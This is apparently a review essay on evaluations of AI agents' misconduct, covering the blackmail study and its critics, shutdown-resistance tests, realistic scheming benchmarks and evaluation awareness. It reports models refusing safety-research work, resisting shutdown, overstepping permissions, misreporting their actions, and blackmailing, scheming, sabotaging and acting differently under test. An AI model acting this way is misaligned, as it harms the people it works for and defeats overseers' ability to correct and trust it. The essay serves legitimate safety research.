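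Summerfield and colleagues complain that studies of AI scheming often lack control conditions. That complaint applies less to this study than to most, because its comparisons show that a model that knew about an affair and had an email account did not resort to blackmail without a motive. But they don't show how often a threatened model would resort to blackmail if it could first appeal to a manager who might listen, which is the comparison that matters most to the critics.

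The researchers acknowledged that their prompts put many important facts close together, which may have created what they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Chekhov advised playwrights not to show a gun unless someone was going to fire it, and a model trained on many stories may likewise make use of an affair because the prompt mentions one. The researchers also said they had seen no such behaviour in real use, but warned against giving models tools and sensitive information with little oversight.

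### Whether the model had a choice

Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario closed off the alternatives to blackmail. Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* quotes the researchers as saying they did this deliberately, to "funnel all misalignment into a single category of behavior". If one model had lied, another had leaked documents and a third had deleted files, their rates would have been hard to compare. However, removing the alternatives also raises the rate of whatever behavior is left. The 96% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how agents would behave in offices where they have other options.

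The results don't support David Sacks's stronger claim that blackmail was the only logical result. Every model could have accepted its replacement, and in about a fifth of its runs, DeepSeek-R1 didn't blackmail anyone. Anthropic's newer models have taken the same test without resorting to blackmail. Blackmail may have been the only effective way to continue the mission, but it is the logical choice only for an agent that puts the mission ahead of the person it is threatening, which safety training is supposed to prevent.

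### The 200 revisions

Lynch's account is consistent with Sacks's claim that the researchers revised the prompt more than 200 times. Lynch wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude", and said the team had to keep adding details before models treated harmful actions as their only option. Sacks also said that the researchers wanted a result that would make headlines. He was at least partly right, since a member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

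Lynch describes the 200 scenarios as a series of versions in which the pressure increased. If they had been independent, a single success would have been weak evidence. Because each version revised the last, the number of revisions roughly indicates how much pressure Claude could withstand, and it is partly reassuring. DeepLearning.AI argues in its summary that if a skilled team had to work this hard to get blackmail, the models' safeguards were working fairly well.

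The essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring this effort by timing how long people take to make a model misbehave. A record of the blackmail rate for every version of the prompt would serve the same purpose. It would show whether the rate rose steadily as the researchers removed the model's other options, or jumped when they added one particular detail.

Lynch's best reply to the charge of tuning is that the researchers developed the prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prompts then worked unchanged on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. thezvi gives this a lot of weight, because a prompt that exploited a quirk of one model should have failed on the others. The essay on contrived evaluations makes the same argument, but exaggerates the consistency by saying every model exceeded 80%.

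Because the behavior transferred to other developers' models, it is unlikely to be an accident of Anthropic's training. The models may share a fault, or the scenario may have been so forceful that almost any model of that generation would have failed. The transfer is less helpful in deciding between these two explanations, because we would expect it under either one. A test that every model fails at a high rate also can't identify which models are more dangerous.

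### Cues in the prompt

Fox Business reports that Sacks also argued the model was following "a form of instruction" rather than scheming. Summerfield and colleagues support a similar suspicion with the history of attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed that chimpanzees had learned to converse in signs. One chimpanzee, Washoe, made the signs for "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues worry that an elaborate scenario can prompt a model in the same way.

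They suggest retelling such experiments with a harmless subject. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and switches between the two. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, but it has the same structure as some experiments in which a model wavers between finishing a task and allowing itself to be shut down. They think the cover story often makes the behaviour look more alarming than it is.

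A sentence in the blackmail study's system prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". One outside tester found that the model's efforts to preserve itself seemed to depend on this sentence, but Lynch answered that the blackmail continued without it.

Further tests by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist help reconcile these reports. Nostalgebraist had called the research "deeply, offensively unserious" and tried to make the scenario more like ordinary business. In the new versions, a company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and its staff behaved more professionally. Claude blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but it often revealed the affair to other employees or invented technical reasons to stop the change. It accepted the change without resistance in only about half the runs.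 Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result.

Nostalgebraist then deleted the suspicious sentence from one of the new versions, and Claude no longer reasoned about its own survival in any of ten runs. Deleting it from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail. These tests were small and informal, but they suggest that the sentence mattered most when the rest of the situation was mild, and that the original scenario had enough other pressure to produce blackmail without it.

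Instructions therefore explain part of the behaviour. They can't easily explain all of it, since models that only followed instructions would have stopped when the prompt told them not to blackmail anyone. It is also a concern that one ordinary-looking sentence can have such an effect, because companies write system prompts in a hurry and could include a similar one without noticing. Another outside project, *From 8B to frontier*, found that permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%.

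Results like these give some support to the main argument of the essay on contrived evaluations, that such tests exist to find out which framings lead to which acts. On this view, an unlikely framing is still useful because the tests aren't meant to describe typical behaviour. But a single scenario tests only one framing. The experiments that changed one sentence at a time show more about where the danger begins than the 96% figure does.

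### Resistance to being shut down

A simpler experiment, also disputed, shows how much wording can matter. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes how Palisade then made the instructions progressively firmer, eventually telling models that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Models resisted less often, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often did.

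Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the same setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it clearly that complying with the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive, and agreed that much of it came from something like a drive to complete tasks. But it said the same clarification had not entirely removed the resistance in its own tests. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and finds large differences between them, so both sides could be right about the models they tested. The paper also reports that models were less likely to obey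 the shutdown instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. That is awkward for developers, who normally put their standing rules in the system prompt.

In the discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one commenter doubted that "ambiguity" was the right word. A model might treat staying switched on as useful for many goals, but not as a strong enough reason to override a clear order. Another replied that the experiment offered little evidence of anything so general, since the model already had a specific task to finish. The distinction matters for predicting when a model will resist shutdown. If it does so only to finish its current task, clear rules about that task may be enough to prevent it, but a general tendency to avoid shutdown could appear in situations that no rule covers.

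The post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* applies DeepMind's explanation to the blackmail study. It notes that models in simple scenarios always complied with a shutdown when nothing in their instructions conflicted with it. This fits the finding that the blackmail nearly disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals. But the two cases differ. Telling a model to finish a set of problems gives it some reason to keep working, while nobody in the simulated office had permitted the model to threaten anyone. Unclear priorities may explain why a model tries to continue its mission, but not why it considers blackmail an acceptable way to do so.

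### The actor and the story

Research from Anthropic has since lent some support to Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain why the Claude 4 models had failed the test. They hypothesize that Claude took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories tend to go. Before safety training, it had been trained on a lot of science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character.

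Even if this is correct, the comparison with an actor may be less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Unlike an actor with a prop gun, an agent with a working email account could send a real threat while continuing what it takes for a story. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Nostalgebraist along these lines, arguing that Claude shouldn't blackmail people even in unrealistic scenarios, and that if it does, safety training has failed, whatever the cause. The actor comparison is more useful for judging how often the behaviour would occur. If the behaviour depends on the prompt reading like a drama, it should be rare among dull emails, and estimating the risk requires finding out how often real work reads like a drama.

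Nostalgebraist's main objection was that the study doesn't identify a real situation that would produce such a prompt and let the model's response do damage. thezvi thinks this is the wrong thing to ask for, because a model that doesn't behave as its developers intended is a problem even if nobody can predict where it will cause trouble. Whether the study needs to identify such a situation depends on how people use the result. A developer can use it to repair the model's training without predicting the next incident, but someone who cites the study as evidence that office agents will blackmail their managers needs that prediction.

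A model's response to a written description of a situation can also differ from its actions in that situation. The 2026 audit *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* argues in its title against inferring one from the other. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' robot experiments, the Claude models looked safer when responding to written descriptions than when controlling the robots. The blackmail test falls between these two formats. The models wrote actual emails instead of saying what they would do, but the whole office was text the researchers had prepared. A written test could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is in use.

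### How later Claude models came to pass

Kutasov and colleagues explain how Anthropic reached the scores of zero that The Next Web (2026) reports for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded misbehaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, which for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user, without tools. When a model worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned before safety training.

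Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test, in which an AI system had a strong goal and declined a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. Surprisingly, this reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. Examples that gave good reasons for refusing worked much better than examples that only showed a refusal.

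Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient training set looked quite unlike the test. In it, a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, so the model had no tools and nothing to gain. This set produced the same improvement as the largest set of examples that resembled the test, though it was about one twenty-eighth the size. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.

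Kutasov and colleagues addressed the influence of science fiction directly in another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and invented stories in which AI systems behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not involve blackmail or similar temptations. In related experiments, the benefits of this kind of training survived further training. These results support the idea that what a model has read about AI affects how it behaves as an agent, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories are responsible.

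These results count against the view that the model resorted to blackmail only because the test was artificial. If a strange prompt had been the only cause, training on advice about other people's dilemmas would have been unlikely to remove the failure. Although the office was fictional, the test also led Anthropic to find a real omission in its safety training.

### Whether the improvement carried over

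A score of zero can mean different things for different models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly on lookalike scenarios, so their scores may show little more than that they had learned to handle this type of situation. In the experiments, this kind of training improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues say that in situations unlike those Sonnet 4.5 was trained on, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. They warn that training on lookalikes can be risky because the model may then pass the test while most of the problem remains.

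The result is more informative for Opus 4.5 and later models, which Anthropic did not train on the lookalike scenarios. The model trained on ethical advice also did best in the broader assessment, which is some evidence of a general improvement. But the blackmail test became famous, and newer models' training data may include accounts of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the study. A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. When researchers suppressed internal signs of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

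*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one simulation, an AI company was about to run an experiment that the agent had already objected to. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in eight of 20 runs, but it told the staff what it had done. In another simulation, Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee disclose confidential information about a misleading safety claim, after the company's leaders had told the model to drop the matter.

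These acts are milder than blackmail, and some readers will sympathize with the second. Lynch and colleagues also caution that they were searching for failures and had developed the first scenario partly on Opus 4.5, so the rate in that scenario can't be fairly compared with other models' rates or used to forecast real use. Still, in both simulations an agent disagreed with its operators and acted without their permission, and Opus 4.5 did so despite its perfect score on the blackmail test.

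## What tests in realistic settings find

Summerfield and colleagues said nobody knew whether models would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting. In 2026, several groups gave agents tasks closer to ordinary work and counted how often the agents misbehaved. The published rates ranged from zero to 99%. Much of the spread comes from what the testers added to the tasks, such as a goal, a threat or a sentence encouraging misconduct.

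### Passages from products and passages written by testers

*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (March 2026), by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, is the study most directly relevant to the dispute. An agent schemes if it secretly pursues an aim that the people in charge of it did not set or would not accept. Hopman and colleagues put agents in realistic settings where they had an opportunity to scheme, and found rates of scheming near zero, with a single exception of 3%.

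The researchers then added text to the agents' prompts. Passages they had written to encourage misconduct raised the rates sharply, but passages from production scaffolds (the standing instructions of agents already in use) rarely did.

Agents schemed much more when the prompt included passages, written by the testers, that encouraged it. They were therefore capable of scheming, and the low rates without encouragement mostly reflect a lack of propensity rather than a failure to work out how to scheme or to notice the opportunity.

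In real use, people write emphatic prompts and leave agents running in loops overnight, which raises a separate question of whether emphatic instructions are enough to make an agent scheme. If they were, the prompt passages taken from products should have led to scheming more often than they did.

This is roughly what critics of contrived tests predicted. Nearly all of the misconduct disappears without the wording that testers wrote to produce it, even though the opportunity remains. Anyone who cites the rate from a heavily reworked prompt as a forecast for deployed agents has to explain why Hopman and colleagues found almost no misconduct.

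The comparison is less reassuring about future agents, because developers keep rewriting their scaffolds. Product passages rarely raised the rate of scheming, but a few may have, and a popular product could expose many users to one of them. Whoever runs an agent can put anything in its system prompt, so the testers' passages could also appear in real use, although few companies would have a reason to write them. It would help to know how much a product passage has to change before agents start to scheme. In Nostalgebraist's small experiments, deleting one sentence changed how Claude reasoned, which suggests that a small change can be enough.

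*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) adds the objection that Hopman and colleagues used only a handful of scenarios and varied the conditions coarsely.

### Environments that first produced nothing

*Propensity Inference*, a much larger study from the UK AI Security Institute, started from the same near-zero rates. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces in which an agent could do something its users would disapprove of. The acts were mostly mild. In one workplace, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about AI.

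In the first versions, the researchers typically saw no misconduct, so they changed the workplaces until models sometimes misbehaved. They then varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict between the agent and the people around it, telling it to act independently or to consult people, and telling it to avoid acts that people would disapprove of. Of the large effects from a stated goal or a conflict, 92% were increases in misconduct.

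These results fit Hopman and colleagues' finding that a prompt's wording strongly affects behaviour. They also cast some doubt on the idea that agents misbehave as part of a plan. Half of the 12 features, such as whether anyone will review the agent's actions, should matter to an agent calculating how to reach a goal. The other half, such as the amount of irrelevant material in the prompt, should matter much less, but the two halves explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything also made little difference, which is odd if the agent was acting for the sake of the result. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to whatever stands out in the story, though they note that their cues about whether the misconduct would work were subtle.

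They also warn that testers who rework a scenario until a model fails can mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in each of 50 versions, and testers run each version 20 times. The worst-looking version will probably show three or four failures by luck alone, a rate of 15–20%. If the testers then remove a threat from that version and run it again, the rate will tend to fall towards 5%, and the threat will look like the cause. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. Luck of this kind can't produce a 96% blackmail rate, but it can badly distort comparisons between rare behaviours.

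Caution explains some of the behavior the study counted as misconduct at least as well as a hidden motive does. Conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asked the assistant to email colleagues about an urgent purchase. In the transcripts, the models had often asked the user for clarification before sending anything, and the study counted this as misconduct because the email didn't go out.

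### Sabotage in real and imitated software work

In a May 2026 study, Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind placed opportunities for sabotage in the company's own internal codebases, where an agent would see real software instead of files written for a test. The Gemini models they tested did not scheme unprompted, but some scheming appeared when prompts urged the models to show more agency or gave them a hidden goal.

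This matches the pattern in Hopman and colleagues' results, and the use of real code makes it harder to attribute the low rates to a toy environment. Unlike the others, the experiments in which testers gave the model a hidden goal measure whether it will pursue and conceal that goal. They show little about whether the model would form such a goal itself.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested agents in a close imitation of real work. They rebuilt the tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a research assistant inside the company might see them. Another model played the user and supplied the results of commands. The agents worked on tasks such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions the model being modified was the one running the agent.

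None of the four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5) committed confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of the flagged runs judged them all false alarms. In most versions, the model playing the user had instructions to convince the agent that the task was against its interests and get it to sabotage the work secretly, so the absence of sabotage is more impressive than it would be in routine coding sessions.

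The test did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research, though the researchers weren't mainly looking for this. The models sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation could be legitimate. The researchers then encountered the same behaviour twice in their own work, including when Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing their test scenarios. These incidents are only anecdotes, but they show that behaviour found in a simulation also occurred in real use.

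### Giving the agent a long-term goal

Ruan and colleagues' results are at the other extreme. They generated 400 scenarios in which an agent had an ordinary short task, files and tools. They tested five models, all old by late 2026: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nothing added, the agents schemed in 22–32% of scenarios. Threatening them with consequences for failure raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. When the prompt gave them an explicit long-term goal, the reported rates rose to 74–81%. With hints about how to pursue the goal, the two Qwen models schemed about 99% of the time.

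The kind of goal explains a lot of this. In one example, the system prompt tells an AI auditor at a bank that its long-term goal is to gain lasting access to the bank's systems and "create dependencies that ensure your continued deployment". An agent that tries to do so is at least partly following instructions. Ruan and colleagues present the results from agents given a goal as a measure of propensity, but propensity is supposed to be what an agent does unasked. These results are better evidence that the models will covertly pursue a harmful aim when given one.

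Nobody supplied a goal in the 22–32% baseline, which makes it look more troubling, but the scenarios were selected. Ruan and colleagues first ran candidate scenarios with a goal and a light hint, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. The baseline therefore measures how often agents scheme in situations already known to provoke scheming, not how common those situations are.

The scoring was also generous, because a run could count as scheming for what the agent wrote in its reasoning, even if it did nothing harmful. Ruan and colleagues validated their automated judge on runs that people had labelled, and reported 83.03% for both accuracy and precision, with no missed cases. These figures are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample as scheming, including the roughly 17% that people had labelled as not scheming. The validation therefore couldn't show whether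 the judge recognizes innocent behaviour. The judge did clear most of the baseline runs, but an unknown share of the ones it flagged may be false alarms.

Changing only how much the prompt demands is a cleaner way to separate obedience from initiative. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) does this with 40 scenarios. In one version of a scenario, the user insists that an analysis must show a statistically significant result. In the other, the user says only that a passing result would improve the chance of acceptance. The files, tools and rules stay the same, so an agent that falsifies data in the second version has gone beyond its orders.

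### A threat without the urgency

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have not been given a harmful goal. It draws on the fraud triangle, a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. Its 35 scenarios cover seven industries, including finance, health care and law. In each scenario, an agent works through two or three simple tasks and comes across signs of a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or cut its access to data, along with an opportunity to do something improper about it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out the immediate time pressure of the original blackmail study.

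Ten models each ran every scenario 25 times, for 875 runs per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 54.6%. Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved in about a third. The rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 18.5% for the small GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2%, or about two runs. These results show that urgency is not necessary for misconduct. Since every model was given identical scenarios, the scenarios alone can't explain the gap of about 62 percentage points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

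Zhang and colleagues then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. No model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs with both gone. With only the opportunity left, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 35.1% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 31.2%, while GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly more often than when the threat was present. This matters for estimating risk because agents with access to a company's systems probably come across improper opportunities far more often than plans to replace them.

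Some of these rates may be too high. The automated judge agreed fairly well with a person who checked 105 answers, but its errors in identifying misconduct often came from classifying neutral phrases as malicious. The realism of the scenarios is also hard to judge. The authors reviewed and revised them by hand until they considered them realistic, which shows little more than that they found the scenarios plausible.

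### Misconduct without a villain

Ordinary time pressure can be enough to make a model propose something unsafe. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in 1,396 generated scenarios that contained no malicious request and always offered a safe way to finish the task. In one example, an agent summarizes patient records in an overwhelmed hospital while a doctor waits and another ambulance is on its way. One of the agent's tools can upload records to an outside service, and the agent proposes using it to speed up the work.

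On average, agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios, but the rate varied widely by type of misconduct. It was 41.5% in scenarios built around disclosing sensitive data, 37.0% in those built around deception, and 0.3% in those built around blackmail. Chen and colleagues read 20 of the failures closely and found that in 16, the agent had recognized the competing considerations and put speed or convenience ahead of safety.

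They also compared what a model says about an act with what it does. Given a summary of the situation, GPT-4.1 approved of the risky act in 3.25% of cases. It chose the act over a safe alternative in 13.5% of cases, and carried it out in about 20% when acting as an agent with tools. As with Claude's simulated robots, the model looked safer in its written answers than in its actions.

These scenarios are milder than the office blackmail scenario, but they are not a sample of ordinary work. The researchers built each one around a motive and a particular risky action, then gave the agent a tool for carrying it out. The harmful act was tempting, though easy to avoid. A rate of 20.9% therefore doesn't mean that agents misbehave in a fifth of their ordinary tasks.

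### What each test supplied

Set side by side, the results look less contradictory than the headline rates do.

| Study | What the testers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopman and colleagues | A realistic setting with an opportunity to scheme | Near zero, with one exception of 3% |
| Hopman and colleagues | The same, plus passages from real products | Rarely a marked rise |
| Hopman and colleagues | The same, plus passages written to encourage misconduct | A sharp rise |
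| Krakovna and colleagues | An opportunity for sabotage in real code | No scheming |
| Krakovna and colleagues | The same, plus urging or a hidden goal | Some scheming |
| Souly and colleagues | An opportunity for sabotage and, in most versions, a persuasive user | No confirmed sabotage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simple office tasks only | 0–1.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A threat and an opportunity | 0.2–62.1%, depending on the model |
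| Chen and colleagues | A tempting shortcut and a tool for taking it | 20.9% on average |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scenarios selected because a model had schemed | 22–32% |
| Ruan and colleagues | The same, plus a long-term goal | 74–81% |

In each study that varied what the testers gave the AI, misconduct generally rose as they added encouragement, temptation or a goal. Comparisons between studies are less exact because the researchers counted different things. Scheming has to be covert, so a count of scheming would exclude many of the hasty data leaks that Chen and colleagues counted. Ruan and colleagues included bad reasoning that led to no action.

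The added material doesn't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues list Hopman and colleagues' study among those whose agents faced both a threat and an opportunity. Yet its rates were near zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 62.1% in Zhang and colleagues' study. Krakovna and colleagues found no unprompted scheming by Gemini models. Differences in the models, the definition of misconduct and the kind of work could all contribute. Only testing the same model on both sets of scenarios would show how much each matters.

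### Whether realistic tests refute the contrived ones

The realistic tests are strong evidence against one conclusion people drew from the blackmail study, that agents with access to office email will commonly blackmail their managers. Chen and colleagues built scenarios to give agents an occasion for blackmail, and the agents almost never did it. In Hopman and colleagues' tests, scheming nearly disappeared when the researchers removed encouragement.

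These results give much less support to the view that the original failure came only from its strange setting. DeepSeek-R1, which usually blackmailed the executive, also misbehaved in 33.1% of Zhang and colleagues' calmer scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test after training on similar situations, but misbehaved in 7.0% of the calmer scenarios, while the later Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' warning that training on situations similar to a test can remove the failure on that test but leave much of the underlying problem. Three models are too few to establish a general link between the two kinds of test, and some models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested.

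Ahlqvist and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by running 149 test instructions with and without their method for making a simulated conversation more realistic. With the method, the score for worrying behaviour fell for GPT-5.5 but rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If misconduct were mainly a reaction to artificial tests, realism should have reduced it.

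The kind of misconduct also changed. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's worrying acts were mostly drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody else to contact. The more realistic tests never combined these conditions. In those tests GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead, so the critics were largely right about this model.

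Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite problem. It tended to refuse when the harm was explicit in a test, but went along when a believable colleague introduced the harm gradually during routine work, often after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look safer than it is by making the wrong choice obvious. Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals during long tasks.

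The comparison is imperfect because the more realistic conversations drifted from their original instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's misconduct still fell in the tests that stayed on topic.

### What zero failures leave open

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose an agent completes 100 independent runs of a scenario without misbehaving. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero, and the usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

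(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a test finds no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. For larger numbers of runs, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs. With no failures in 875 runs, the rate could be as high as about 0.34%, and lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Souly and colleagues don't say how many runs they made, so readers can't calculate a bound from their finding of no sabotage.

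The number of incidents a 3% failure rate would cause in use depends on how often the tested scenario arises. If a company's agents perform a million tasks a day and one in 1,000 resembles the scenario, a 3% failure rate would produce 30 incidents a day, or about 11,000 a year. If only one task in a million resembles it, the same rate would produce about 11 a year. The same calculation applies to the one setting in which Hopman and colleagues observed a rate of 3%.

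The bound also applies only to the scenario that the testers ran. Running one scenario a hundred times teaches testers a lot about it but almost nothing about other scenarios, so the number of different situations often matters more than the number of runs. If an agent never misbehaves in ten scenarios drawn at random from a larger set, it could still misbehave in up to 26% of the set. With 35 scenarios, the figure is 8%.

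This matters because agents misbehave at different rates in different situations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents took the risky action far more often in scenarios about sensitive data than in scenarios about blackmail. Suppose an agent misbehaves 70% of the time in 2% of situations and never in the rest, much as OLMo 3 copied its training data on a few prompts. Its overall failure rate is 1.4%, but a test of ten random situations has an 82% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, even if each situation is run a thousand times.

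The second reading, that realistic tests have sampled too few situations to refute the contrived ones, therefore holds only for rare failures. If agents schemed in a third of ordinary work settings, even ten scenarios would very probably have revealed it. But a handful of scenarios in which agents did no harm can't rule out a small class of situations in which an agent reliably does, and the office scenario from the blackmail test might belong to such a class.

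Researchers also don't draw their scenarios at random from the work an agent will do in the future. They write the ones they can think of, or ask a model to generate them, so the bounds don't cover situations that neither would produce. Souly and colleagues raise a related problem that more runs can't solve. An agent that sabotages work only when it is confident that nobody will catch it could pass any number of tests in which it has the slightest doubt.

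## Whether the model treats the test as a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make the model look better or worse than it would be in use. A model that doubts a situation is real may act more carefully, but it may also take a set of staged emails for a story and write the blackmail that seems to fit the plot, since it expects no real victim.

### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

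A model may be able to identify a test when asked, mention unprompted that it might be in a test, or change its behaviour because of that possibility. Researchers have used the term "evaluation awareness" for all three, but a model can do one without the others.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Like Ahlqvist and colleagues, Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit, but this assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

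The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. It may have taken them for useful work that came from a benchmark, in which case there is no simple answer to whether it thought they were tests.

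A model's answers are also a poor guide to what it represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern in the activations of each of six open models that distinguished test prompts from users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But on the honesty benchmark MASK, at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The models were hardly more likely to mention a test on prompts where the internal signal was stronger.

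A model that seems to recognize a test is sometimes only responding to its format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and found that several of the better detectors were mostly recognizing the layout of benchmark questions. When the layout no longer matched the purpose of the prompt, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51, about the level of guessing.

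A model can also keep acting differently in tests after it stops mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then suppressed every remark about testing that they could detect in its reasoning. The model still added the annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. A drop in remarks about testing is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less.

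### Evidence that suspicion improves behaviour

In one version of the 2025 blackmail study, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This counts against Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor, because a model that was only performing should have blackmailed at least as often when it wrote that it was being tested.

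However, the researchers did not control what the model concluded. Something else in its reasoning could have led it both to call the situation a test and to behave well. It could also have written that the situation was real without having reached a conclusion internally.

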